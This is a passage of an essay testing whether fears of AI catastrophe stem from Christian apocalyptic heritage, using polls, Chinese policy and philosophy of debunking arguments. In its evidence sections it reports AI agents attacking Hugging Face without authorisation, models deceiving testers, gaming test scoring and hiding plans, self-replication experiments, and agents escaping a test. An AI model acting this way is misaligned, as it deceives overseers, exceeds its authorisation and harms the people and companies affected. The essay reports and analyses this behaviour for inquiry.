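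Newer polls are larger and ask about AI instead of robots. In a 25-country survey that the Pew Research Center published in October 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In South Korea the figure was 16 percent, the lowest of any country in the survey, including Japan. Christians make up about 1 percent of Japan's population and a far larger share of South Korea's, so if the cultural-origins claim were right, South Koreans should have been more worried than the Japanese. Comparing the Philippines, where about nine in ten people are Christians, with Thailand or Vietnam would be a stronger test.

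A defender could point to a different poll, the 2019 World Risk Poll, which asked people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next twenty years. Oxford researchers who analysed the answers found that 49 percent of people in Latin America and 47 percent in North America expected mostly harm, compared with only 11 percent in East Asia. The gap is in the direction the defender expects.

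### Why a country average can't identify a religious cause

Even a large gap between countries doesn't show that religion caused it. Suppose, for illustration, that a pollster finds these results in two countries.

| | Christians in the population | Christians who fear AI | Others who fear AI | Everyone who fears AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 44% |
| Country B | 10% | 10% | 20% | 19% |

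Within each country, Christians are less afraid of AI than non-Christians. Country A has far more Christians, but fear of AI is more than twice as high there because something else about the country makes everyone more afraid. The national averages don't show this, so a newspaper could reasonably report that fear of AI is higher in Christian countries.

Countries differ in many ways besides religion. East Asians have seen technology make their countries much richer within living memory, while many Americans associate automation with closed factories. Newspapers, films, schools and governments differ too. A pollster who compares America with China can't tell which of these differences matters, because they are all present at once.

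Causation may even run from AI to religion. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) argue that robots and AI are one reason people are becoming less religious. If they are right, automation could make a country both less religious and more used to machines. It would then seem that the country was calm about AI because it was secular, when automation had contributed to both.

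A better study would compare Christians, Buddhists and nonreligious people within South Korea, which has plenty of each. Researchers would ask participants what religion they grew up in, how much they know about AI, and how likely they think human extinction is. If people from Christian families gave higher estimates than similar people from Buddhist families, the cultural-origins claim would have its first good survey evidence.

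### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials have warned about losing control of AI, which counts against the idea that Confucian culture leaves no room for the fear. China's internet regulator updates its AI Safety Governance Framework every year. The 2025 version warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, with a risk of its "competing with humanity for control" (quoted in a Wall Street Journal report also run by Mint, 2026). The 2026 update adds that AI is getting better at acting on people's behalf, operating in the physical world and deceiving people.

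The 2025 passage covers three of the four premises of the AI catastrophe argument (capability, unintended aims and loss of control) but not the fourth, that AI would then kill everyone. Xi Jinping, China's leader, said in July 2026 that AI must always stay under human control. More recently, Chan reports, a senior official at the same regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited American AI systems that had escaped from their tests.

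The prediction is wrong if it means that Chinese officials ignore the danger, but some evidence supports a weaker version. Chan finds that extinction isn't central to Chinese policy and that most of the country's AI rules deal with deepfakes, politically sensitive answers, child safety and emotional dependence on chatbots. The state security minister's September 2026 essay didn't mention extinction.

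Chinese officials without a Christian background found the idea serious enough to put in a government document. A defender could also say that the regulator took the idea from Western researchers, which may well be true, since Chinese readers follow Western debates about AI closely. But if Confucian culture made the fear hard to take seriously, we would expect the officials to have left it out.

### Other explanations for Chinese scepticism

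Three explanations for the remaining difference don't involve religion. The first is that China's AI lags behind the most advanced systems. Some researchers at Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that the technology was still too immature for an existential threat to be close. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same habit of assessing how their work affects society, which is a difference in professional culture rather than religion.

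Some signs suggest that Chinese concern is already rising as the country's models improve and accidents happen. According to Mint, Chinese officials reacted with alarm to Anthropic's Mythos, an AI system that finds security flaws, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Z.AI said in August 2026 that it had. The company plans to build AI that improves itself, and its co-founder Tang Jie also promised billions of dollars for understanding how AI makes decisions. Chinese state media widely covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because many of the Westerners who warn about extinction, including Yudkowsky, have never worked at a leading AI company.

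Trust in state control is a second explanation. The woman in Beijing who told the New York Times that the authorities could cut off the electricity was trusting the police rather than drawing on philosophy. Chinese companies must also register most new public AI models and pass official tests before releasing them, which may reassure people.

*AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. Chinese participants rated AI traffic surveillance as less risky, more transparent and more acceptable than Europeans and Americans did, but all three groups rated ordinary traffic surveillance about the same. If the Chinese participants had simply trusted the authorities more, they should have rated ordinary surveillance more favorably too. The difference may therefore reflect their view of AI more than their view of the state.

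The third explanation is suspicion of American motives. In his essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world and that America should keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. A Chinese reader of any religion might wonder whether his warning was really about safety. According to the Trivium China Podcast, the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst, argued on the podcast that China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

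President Trump, whose most loyal supporters include white evangelicals, also rejected the slowdown. His administration said America couldn't slow down because China wasn't, and Trump wrote that China was the only one happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. China's foreign ministry treated the same proposal as an American attempt to hold China back. The two governments responded in much the same way, although one leads a mostly Christian country and the other is officially atheist.

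## When a belief's origin counts against it

Suppose researchers surveyed South Koreans and found that a Christian upbringing makes people more afraid of AI. That wouldn't settle whether anyone should be less afraid, because a belief can come from a religious upbringing and still be true.

The Greek poet Xenophanes, born in the sixth century BCE, observed that Ethiopians gave their gods dark skin and snub noses, while Thracians gave theirs blue eyes and red hair. He added that if horses had hands, they would draw gods that looked like horses. He was tracing religious beliefs to their cultural origins, yet he still believed in a supreme god, one who looked nothing like a human being.

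### Discovery and justification

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of an origin that has no bearing on its truth. Someone who dismisses a warning because it sounds like Revelation commits this fallacy, and so does someone who trusts the doctrine of the unity of heaven and humanity because it is ancient.

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, how a thinker arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, how the thinker shows others that the idea is sound. A scientist may get a theory from a dream, a quarrel or a hymn. The source may interest a historian, but other scientists mainly want to know whether the theory passes its tests.

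The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed in 1865 that the six carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Twenty-five years later, he said the idea had come to him as he dozed by the fire. He had seen chains of atoms twisting like snakes, and one had seized its own tail.

Some historians doubt that Kekulé ever had the dream of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Such a snake is also an old symbol in alchemy, so an unfriendly colleague could have dismissed the benzene ring as alchemy. Chemists instead tested the ring by counting compounds. If the carbons form a regular ring with one hydrogen atom on each, all six positions are alike, so replacing any single hydrogen with chlorine should give the same substance, and it did. Replacing two hydrogens gave three different substances, but Kekulé's first formula implied four, so he revised it. In 1929 the crystallographer Kathleen Lonsdale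 used X-rays to show a flat, regular ring in a closely related compound.

If a historian proved that Kekulé had made up his dream about the snake, chemists wouldn't have to change any formulas. In the speech where he told the story, Kekulé himself encouraged his listeners to dream, but to test their dreams when awake before publishing them.

### Kahane's debunking argument

A belief's origin sometimes counts against it. A juror who decided by tossing a coin that the defendant was guilty isn't justified in believing it, even if the defendant did it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, explains how such a case differs from a harmless one like Kekulé's.

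Kahane uses Karl Marx's views on alienation to show that a belief's origin need not count against it. Marx may have had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing, and someone has suggested that this was the source of those views. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to doubt them for that reason. A critic has to find flaws in Marx's arguments. A belief based on a coin toss is different because the toss has no connection with the truth and the believer has nothing else to go on. Kahane calls a way of forming beliefs "off track" if it doesn't track the truth, and he builds the debunking argument from two premises.

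1. Causal premise: a certain process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. Epistemic premise: that process is off track.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

To debunk the warnings about AI, a critic would have to argue that people think machines might kill everyone because they inherited the Christian expectation that the world will end, and that this expectation is no guide to what machines will do.

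The epistemic premise, that apocalyptic religion is an unreliable source of beliefs about AI, is plausible. William Miller's followers expected Christ to return by 1844 and were wrong, as was everyone who had set an earlier date for the end of the world. This record is a little unfair as evidence, because nobody would be left to consult it if one of those predictions had come true. But the apocalyptic tradition formed under Greek and Roman rule, and there's no reason to think it contains reliable information about computers.

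The causal premise is much harder to establish. Every belief has some causes unrelated to its truth. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which casts no doubt on relativity. The debunking argument works only if the off-track process explains the belief so completely that nothing truth-tracking contributed to it. A church childhood that made someone curious about the end of the world wouldn't be enough to debunk their belief if they later read the arguments about AI and found them convincing.

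A very old heritage also does little to explain a recent change, such as the sudden appearance of AI in newspaper talk of apocalypse. If Geraci is right that apocalyptic believers are optimists, Yudkowsky's move from hope to fear even went against the tradition. A critic could answer that Yudkowsky exchanged heaven for hell, and that both are in the Bible. The critic would then have to show that Yudkowsky would have changed his mind whatever arguments he had come across.

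The critic might suspect that such arguments only disguise the inherited fear. Kahane allows for this. Someone may form a belief for a bad reason, then look for better reasons and end up holding the belief because of them. Someone else may look for reasons but accept only those that suit the belief, which is rationalisation. The two can look the same from the outside, but one way to tell them apart is to see whether the person gives up an argument when it fails, as Kekulé gave up his first formula.

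Even a successful debunking argument neither shows that the belief is false nor justifies believing the opposite. A juror who decides by flipping a coin may still reach the right verdict. Kahane also distinguishes whether a person's belief *is* justified from whether it *could* be, perhaps by reasons already available. A government setting AI policy needs to know how dangerous AI is, and it can find that out without settling whether Yudkowsky's belief is justified.

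Kahane complains that writers in some parts of the humanities and social sciences often skip all of this. They propose a surprising hypothesis about where a view came from, treat it as established, and conclude that the view is discredited. Ruby Thelot's essay on AI and the apocalypse argues in roughly this way.

### Doubts about the value of the future

Debunking arguments work best on beliefs about value, because people soon run out of reasons for them. Someone who thinks that pain is bad in itself usually can't derive this from a more basic belief. If a critic shows that the intuition came from a process unlikely to lead to the truth, the belief may have no support left. Kahane quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who suggests that people may think as they do about abortion, suicide and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years.

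A follower of Löwith could say the same about the belief that extinction would be uniquely bad. If people believe this only because it feels right, and it feels right only because they inherited Christian ideas, they should be less confident in it.

But this kind of argument assumes that there are facts about value that the intuition could be wrong about, an assumption Kahane notices debunkers often overlook. Someone who thinks that values come from what people care about, rather than from independent facts, can accept the whole history and still care about the distant future. Whether AI could kill us doesn't raise this difficulty, because the answer is factual whatever anyone cares about. So religious history threatens some people's estimate of how bad extinction would be more than their estimate of how likely it is.

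### White and Srinivasan on what origins can show

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a man who believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is named Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory is both a cause of his belief and a good reason for it. Someone who says "you just believe that because you work on AI" names a cause and, by saying "just", assumes that it isn't also a reason. Working on AI may distort someone's judgement, but it's also how people learn about AI.

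White doubts that information about a belief's origin does much by itself to undermine the belief. An example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen makes these doubts easier to understand. Cohen, who studied at Oxford, noticed that philosophers trained there in his day generally accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those trained at Harvard generally rejected it. He suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, and this made him uneasy.

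He had reason to be uneasy because he had learned that many equally clever and well-informed people disagreed with him, though perhaps not because of where he had studied. The disagreement would have been troubling even if they had all gone to Oxford. Similarly, if an engineer in California who is worried about AI learns that good engineers in Beijing aren't, both sides have a reason to look at the arguments again, and neither needs a theory about the other's religion to do so.

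The Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan calls Cohen's kind of unease "genealogical anxiety". In "Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking" (2019), she doubts that tracing where our ideas came from will often show that we aren't justified in holding them. Someone who grew up among people who reasoned well was lucky, but the luck doesn't make that person's beliefs any worse.

Srinivasan thinks histories of ideas can also show an idea's effects, such as whom it serves and what it leads people to overlook, and so help us decide whether to keep using it. On this view, a historian of AI warnings could ask whether talk of godlike machines helps companies raise money, or distracts politicians from the harm AI already does. These are good questions, but a person could answer yes to both and still think AI might kill everyone.

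The same questions apply to the cultural-origins claim. A reader can use it as an excuse not to read the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, an official in Beijing can use it to reject an American proposal without discussing the technology, and an American investor can use it to resist regulation. These uses don't show that the claim is false.

### When to ask where a belief came from

A belief's origin matters most when people rely on somebody else's word. If a friend says a restaurant is terrible, it's useful to know that his brother owns the one next door. Most of us can't assess a paper on how AI systems form goals, so we go by what experts think. Anyone who adopts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction is relying on his judgement, and has good reason to ask what shaped it.

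Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when their beliefs share a source. Ten witnesses who saw a crash separately are better evidence than ten who heard about it from the same neighbour. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, made a related point about evolution: if we would all have an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we all have it is no evidence that it is justified. If a shared religious background explained why so many Western researchers fear AI, their number would be weaker evidence that the danger is real.

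Agreement within a field can also reflect who joined it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any pleasant experience they liked. Most philosophers think his example shows that pleasure isn't all that matters. Kahane reports that Tim Mulgan has observed that many undergraduates aren't convinced, and that few of these students become professional philosophers. Similarly, people who find the extinction argument silly rarely spend their careers on it, so we should expect AI safety researchers to find it convincing. People who think AI will kill everyone may be less likely to take a job building it, so we should give less weight to the calm of some AI developers too.

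The second case is a belief that rests only on intuition. Suppose someone has a strong feeling that AI will end badly but rejects every argument for thinking so. If this person spent years in a church that preached about the Antichrist, the feeling is probably weak evidence. The same is true of a feeling that everything will be fine, if it has a similar history.

An origin can also explain why people considered one possibility and ignored others. Reichenbach's distinction is less helpful here, because discovery and justification affect each other. Detectives might suspect a man only because they dislike his family. Their prejudice doesn't matter if they find his fingerprints on the knife, but it matters a lot if they find only that he was in town that night and had no alibi, because they would have found the same about many other people if they had looked.

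Critics of AI warnings could reasonably argue that people who expect the end of the world may look for ways a new technology could bring it about, and that with enough imagination they will find one. A merely possible story about extinction is then weak evidence, because these people would find one whether or not the danger was real. Settling the matter requires evidence that depends on whether the danger is real, such as the calculation that answered Edward Teller's question about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

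If Western researchers think first of sudden extinction, they may pay too little attention to slower dangers, such as people coming to depend on machines for friendship. Chinese officials who think first of social stability may pay too little attention to sudden extinction. The history of an idea is a useful reason to look for other dangers, but it doesn't make the original danger any smaller.

### What people on each side argue about

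Researchers can look at the reasons people give to investigate whether the fear of AI rests on a bare intuition. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) did this with nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, an American series of long interviews on which many AI researchers have appeared. They wanted to know where the arguments on each side diverge, not why guests came to hold their beliefs, which is what the cultural-origins claim is about.

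The researchers used three AI models to split each guest's reasoning into steps and sort the steps into five kinds. This analysis yielded 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about extinction and similar risks. They then paired the optimists with the pessimists and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that wouldn't disappear if the pair settled some other point first.

| What the pair disagreed about | Share of root disagreements | Share of all the steps in their arguments |
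|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 29% |
| What will happen | 26% | 11% |
| Present or past facts | 19% | 39% |
| What is good or bad | 11% | 17% |
| What words mean | 4% | 5% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks the dangers are manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop bad ones, and whether people's past success in finding countermeasures is evidence about a disaster they would have only one chance to prevent. None of these disagreements depends on a view about God or the end of time.

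Some critics say that people fear AI because of films and novels. Koçak and colleagues found a little evidence of this in the guests' stated reasons. In four arguments, from four speakers, machines turned on their makers, as in *Terminator* or *Frankenstein*. The most common pessimistic argument, with fourteen examples from twelve speakers, was that a very capable AI would pursue goals that left no place for humans. Films may have made this argument easier to imagine, but critics who want to refute it still have to say what is wrong with it.

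The study can't rule out a hidden religious motive because, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge, the reasons people express may not be the ones that led them to their opinions. One podcast about science and technology is a narrow sample, and its guests have an incentive to sound scientific. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 arguments that the models had extracted, but they checked the arguments against AI-written summaries rather than the interviews themselves.

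The study does show that people who fear AI have offered many arguments that anybody can examine, though those arguments may be bad. Their fear is therefore unlike the juror's verdict, which was based only on a coin toss.

The investor Marc Andreessen called the extinction arguments religious speculation on the podcast, but he was criticizing their content rather than their origin. He said they make no predictions anyone could check, and that they contradict themselves by imagining an AI clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow an instruction blindly. This is a much better objection than tracing the arguments to the Book of Revelation, because it would apply equally if a Buddhist made them. In his own interview, Yudkowsky answered by describing particular steps, such as an AI finding a security flaw and using it to reach the internet. Researchers can test whether AI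 systems can do that, even if they can't safely test whether one would go on to kill everybody.

### Applying the same suspicion to calm

Anyone who explains away an opponent's belief should check whether a similar explanation applies to their own. Kahane uses Singer to show how easily such explanations can backfire. Singer blames Christianity for some common moral beliefs. Nietzsche also thought Christianity had distorted European morality, but he would have seen Singer's own view, that people should care equally about everyone's welfare, as a perfect example of the distortion.

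If fear of AI is suspect because it comes from Christianity, then calm about AI that comes from a tradition of harmony is suspect for the same reason. Zhang Zai called all things his companions nine centuries before anyone built a computer, so his doctrine is no more reliable a guide to superintelligence than the Book of Revelation. Someone who rejects both views because of their origins would need other evidence to decide whether AI is dangerous.

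Christianity may also have made people less worried about extinction, through the old confidence that God wouldn't let humanity die out and the hopes of salvation that Geraci finds in the robotics books. If a Christian origin were enough to discredit a belief about AI, it would discredit Ray Kurzweil's optimism too.

Anyone who counts origins against the fear but not against other beliefs therefore needs a reason for treating the fear differently. One possible reason is that predictions of the world's imminent end have always been wrong. But that record supports calm about the end of the world in general, and people have been wrong more often when they were calm about particular technologies. At Bikini Atoll in 1954, for example, a hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the force that physicists had predicted.

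Andreessen gave a better reason on the podcast when he said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. By that standard, people who doubt the warnings need no special defence, because people don't normally have to prove that a new machine won't kill everyone. He may be right about the burden of proof, but whether the claim is extraordinary depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them. Either way, his reason would be just as strong if the warnings had no Christian heritage.

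## Applying the test to the arguments for AI catastrophe

The argument for AI catastrophe is supported by both test results and guesses, with more guesswork in the later premises than in the earlier ones. Upbringing has little influence on a result that researchers in Shanghai and California can both get by running the same test, but it may have a good deal of influence on a guess about what a machine far smarter than people would do.

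### What AI systems can do

METR, an American research group, times how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. That length was about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks aren't suited to making them, but whether a system completes a task doesn't depend on the tester's religion.

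Whether the improvement will continue and extend to planning, persuasion and war is a matter of judgement. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, writes in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that today's systems are very good at particular problems, which isn't the same as being more intelligent than people at everything. Someone who expects the end of the world may extrapolate a trend too quickly, but will find out within a few years whether it has held.

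### Whether they pursue aims nobody intended

Experiments increasingly show that AI systems can deceive people, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some can tell a test from real use. Others exploit flaws in how a test scores them, and learn to hide their plans to do so. In August 2026 METR reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the unauthorised attack on Hugging Face in July.

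Researchers can check what a system did more easily than what it was aiming at. Anyone can check a log to see whether a program copied its files just before a shutdown. Saying that the program wanted to live is an interpretation, and a person brought up on *Frankenstein* might reach it sooner than someone who wasn't. The premise requires only a system that reliably works towards a result its makers didn't intend, whether or not it wants to live.

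Nobody knows whether these faults will grow as the systems improve or whether engineers will train them away. Some optimists among the podcast guests whose arguments Koçak and colleagues analysed reasoned that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, whereas animals' drives evolved. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that companies design their systems' drives. The two sides disagree about how training works, which researchers can investigate.

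### Whether people could lose control

In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international group of researchers define loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear way for people to regain it. They think researchers can increasingly study this risk by measuring what systems can do, how often they do it, and how both change over time.

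Some of the work they cite comes from China, where the fear of AI catastrophe is supposed to be foreign. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves. Meta's succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten. The researchers had told the systems to copy themselves, so the experiment measured ability rather than inclination, but it is still direct evidence for part of this premise.

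The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the evidence is still too limited to show whether the abilities and tendencies of today's AI systems would develop into a real loss of control. Researchers also haven't settled how capable a system must be before governments should require safeguards. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is.

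Koçak and colleagues analyzed a disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both give reasons specific enough to examine. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also thinks breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of errors for a century or more. He adds that a system able to rewrite itself could store parts of its code where nobody is looking.

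Researchers can already test how well one AI system detects manipulation by another, but they can't test whether control over AI would last a century. People therefore have to judge how well the early results predict the long term. An earlier project brought experts with opposing views together for months of structured discussion, and their views barely converged.

### From loss of control to extinction

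The step from losing control of AI to everyone dying has the least evidence. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. He also wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

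A common reply is that nobody should expect to foresee a superior mind's plans. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting a single move. But the beginner is sure because grandmasters have beaten many beginners before and because the rules define losing. No AI has yet competed against humanity in that way, and an AI could get what it wanted without killing everyone. People who have inherited the belief that a higher power will end the world may not notice these gaps in the argument.

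Walsh thinks these arguments confuse intelligence with power. In Nick Bostrom's best-known example, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclips. Walsh replies that it would need planning permission, that opponents would take it to court, and that activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. This is a good reply if the AI still needs permission, but the argument is about an AI that people can no longer stop. Walsh's stronger point is that very clever people rarely get their way just by being clever.

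He also discusses two more familiar threats, one of which is an engineered virus. Researchers at Stanford recently used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, and a mail-order laboratory made them from the genetic sequences, for a few hundred thousand dollars at most. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* reports that Walsh doubts a virus would kill everyone, because germs that spread easily tend to be less deadly and Covid-19 killed less than 1 percent of humanity. But that tendency comes from evolution, and someone designing a virus might get around it or release several viruses at once.

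Walsh thinks a nuclear war fought with the remaining weapons could kill about half of humanity, mostly through famine. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that existing safeguards prevented AI from causing anyone to use nuclear weapons, though this could change if governments built AI into launch decisions. In RAND's scenario for an engineered disease, people rather than an AI planned and carried out the attack.

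None of this rules out an AI that combines several disasters and then hunts down the survivors, but it means that anyone who gives a probability for this is relying on a general sense of what a much cleverer opponent could do. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the probability above 10 percent within a decade. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on the same risks, told the Los Angeles Times that the arguments are unsound. Hubinger, Walsh and Guerrero-Saade all work for Western institutions, so Western culture alone can't explain why they disagree.

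### How much the warnings count as evidence

For someone who relies on experts, the strength of the warnings as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing them if AI is going to kill everyone divided by the chance of hearing them if it isn't.

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates. Imagine 1,000 worlds that have reached our stage of AI development.

1. In 100 of these worlds, AI will kill everyone. This is the starting estimate of 10 percent.
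2. Experts issue widespread warnings in 90 percent of the doomed worlds, which makes 90 worlds.
3. They issue the same warnings in 60 percent of the 900 safe worlds, which makes 540 worlds. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5.
4. We hear warnings, so we must be in one of 90 + 540 = 630 worlds. The chance that ours is doomed is 90 ÷ 630, or about 14 percent.

Now suppose that inherited religious feeling would lead experts to issue these warnings no matter how safe AI was. They would then issue them in 90 percent of the safe worlds too, or 810 of them. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, and the chance that AI is dangerous given a warning becomes 90 ÷ 900, or 10 percent.

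| Warnings if AI is lethal | Warnings if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |

With these figures, a critic who proves the whole historical case lowers the estimate by about four percentage points, to 10 percent. It falls no further because the critic has shown only that the warnings are uninformative, and, as Kahane argued, removing a reason for a belief doesn't give us a reason to believe the opposite. To lower the estimate further this way, the critic would have to show that experts are less likely to warn people when the danger is real than when it isn't.

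The same arithmetic applies to other motives. Guerrero-Saade thinks that frightening scenarios help AI companies recruit a certain type of employee. If he is right, the companies have a reason to encourage the warnings whether or not they are true, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

The starting estimate has to come from something other than the warnings, such as a person's own view of the four premises. Someone who copied Geoffrey Hinton's figure has already counted his warning. If they stop trusting Hinton, they also have to change their starting estimate, but only to what the remaining evidence supports.

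### Failed predictions of the end of the world

Another argument against the warnings is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum essay by a student of philosophy and religious studies, presents a careful version of this objection. It argues that anyone who makes a new prediction of this kind must explain how it differs from the failed ones and why that difference makes it believable.

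According to the student, climate scientists can do this, but evangelicals who rely on scripture can't. A later assessment of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 found that all correctly projected warming and 10 roughly matched its rate. AI researchers, by contrast, had a history of broken promises. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that most people in the field were disappointed with its first 25 years. Japan launched an expensive AI project in 1981 and ended it in 1992, having achieved little. The student concluded that Toby Ord was wrong to give AI a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century and climate change only about 0.1 percent.

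The student was right to ask for a record, but these failures concern how fast machines would become clever, not whether clever machines would kill us. They bear on the capability premise, where the record has since changed. One commenter pointed out that progress had recently been faster than forecast, as when a computer beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and the student agreed that this made the warnings somewhat more credible. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, argues that people who dismissed futuristic scenarios have also made serious mistakes. But forecasters who were right about capability could still be wrong about extinction.

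The student also told a commenter that AI would become a higher priority than climate change if a general AI existed but was contained, and even more so if one had nearly escaped. Today's systems may not be general enough to count, but agents have broken out of a test and attacked a real company, so that condition is much closer to being met than it was in 2022.

Other commenters questioned the comparison with climate science. Most climate scientists don't predict human extinction, so their accurate temperature forecasts don't show that they can predict extinction either. One commenter noted that a scientist had proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before anyone could measure the warming, and asked whether that made him a prophet. A good theory can justify a prediction before there is any track record, but AI researchers have no such theory of machine goals.

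It makes sense to group past predictions by how people arrived at them. William Miller calculated his date from the Book of Daniel, and most of the failed dates in the list Ruby Thelot cites also come from religious believers. Their failures are strong evidence against calculating dates from scripture but have little to do with experiments on software.

Secular experts who reasoned from a mechanism and a trend are a fairer comparison, and a less comfortable one for people who warn about AI. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Farmers grew far more food than he expected, and famine on that scale never came. But some experts have been right. A physicist who said in 1942 that a single bomb would soon destroy a city would have been correct, though most people would have thought the claim mad. The pandemic board's warning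 in 2019 came true within months.

### Why nobody sees a correct extinction forecast

Nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of human extinction, so every generation that looks back will find only failed ones, however good the forecasters were. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the disasters we couldn't have survived to observe an "anthropic shadow", and argued that it makes us underestimate such dangers when we judge them by the past.

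The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this is a mistake. He imagines a planet with occasional giant eruptions, each with a 90 percent chance of ending all life. The inhabitants find traces of two eruptions in 22 generations. They might worry that eruptions really happen in half of all generations and that they have just been lucky. They can compare that possibility with the possibility that the true rate is the 1 in 11 they have observed.

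1. If eruptions happen in half of all generations, the chance of this exact sequence of eruptions and quiet generations is (1/2)²², or about 1 in 4.2 million.
2. If they happen in 1 generation out of 11, the chance is (1/11)² × (10/11)²⁰, or about 1 in 814.
3. At either rate, the chance that life survives both eruptions is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100. Both figures shrink by the same amount, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

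The inhabitants should therefore favour the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1. Someone watching from Mars, who would be alive whatever happened, should draw the same conclusion from the same record.

If Thomas is right, our long survival is evidence that old dangers, such as asteroids and volcanoes, rarely kill everyone. But he also says we have little evidence about catastrophes that would come from a new technology. People lived for hundreds of thousands of years without AI, so their survival shows almost nothing about how dangerous AI is.

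The list of failed prophecies still has some relevance, because it shows how often people raise the alarm when nothing is about to happen. That is a reason to think warnings would be common even in the safe worlds of the example above, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. At a ratio of exactly 1, the warnings would be worthless as evidence, but they still wouldn't be evidence that AI is safe.

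### What a religious origin should change

If the warnings were proven to have come from Christianity, researchers would still have a good reason to reconsider which disasters they study. The student's Forum essay objects to Ord's picture of a single machine that takes control from humanity at a single moment. The student argues that people have been handing over decisions for years, and that by 2018 machines already made about 80 percent of the daily decisions on the American stock market. On this view, the danger comes from many ordinary programs that pursue profit whatever the harm. The Singapore group raises another easily overlooked possibility, that people might deliberately release an AI that acts on its own.

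Researchers should also check their vocabulary. Thelot describes the superintelligence in these warnings as "quasi-magical", and writers who use words such as "godlike" invite that description. A researcher can ask whether a program could copy itself to a computer that its operators can't reach, instead of asking whether a superintelligence will escape. If a warning stops sounding convincing when put in plain terms, it probably relied too much on its original wording to persuade.

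Predicted dates deserve particular suspicion, because none of the four premises contains one and end-time movements have been most reliably wrong about dates. An engineer who suspects that "by the end of the decade" feels natural only because of an inherited expectation that the end is near should spread the risk over a longer period, but needn't lower the total. That change could affect policy, since a government might need an emergency ban if it expects the danger within four years, but would have time to pay for research first if it expects the danger within fifty.

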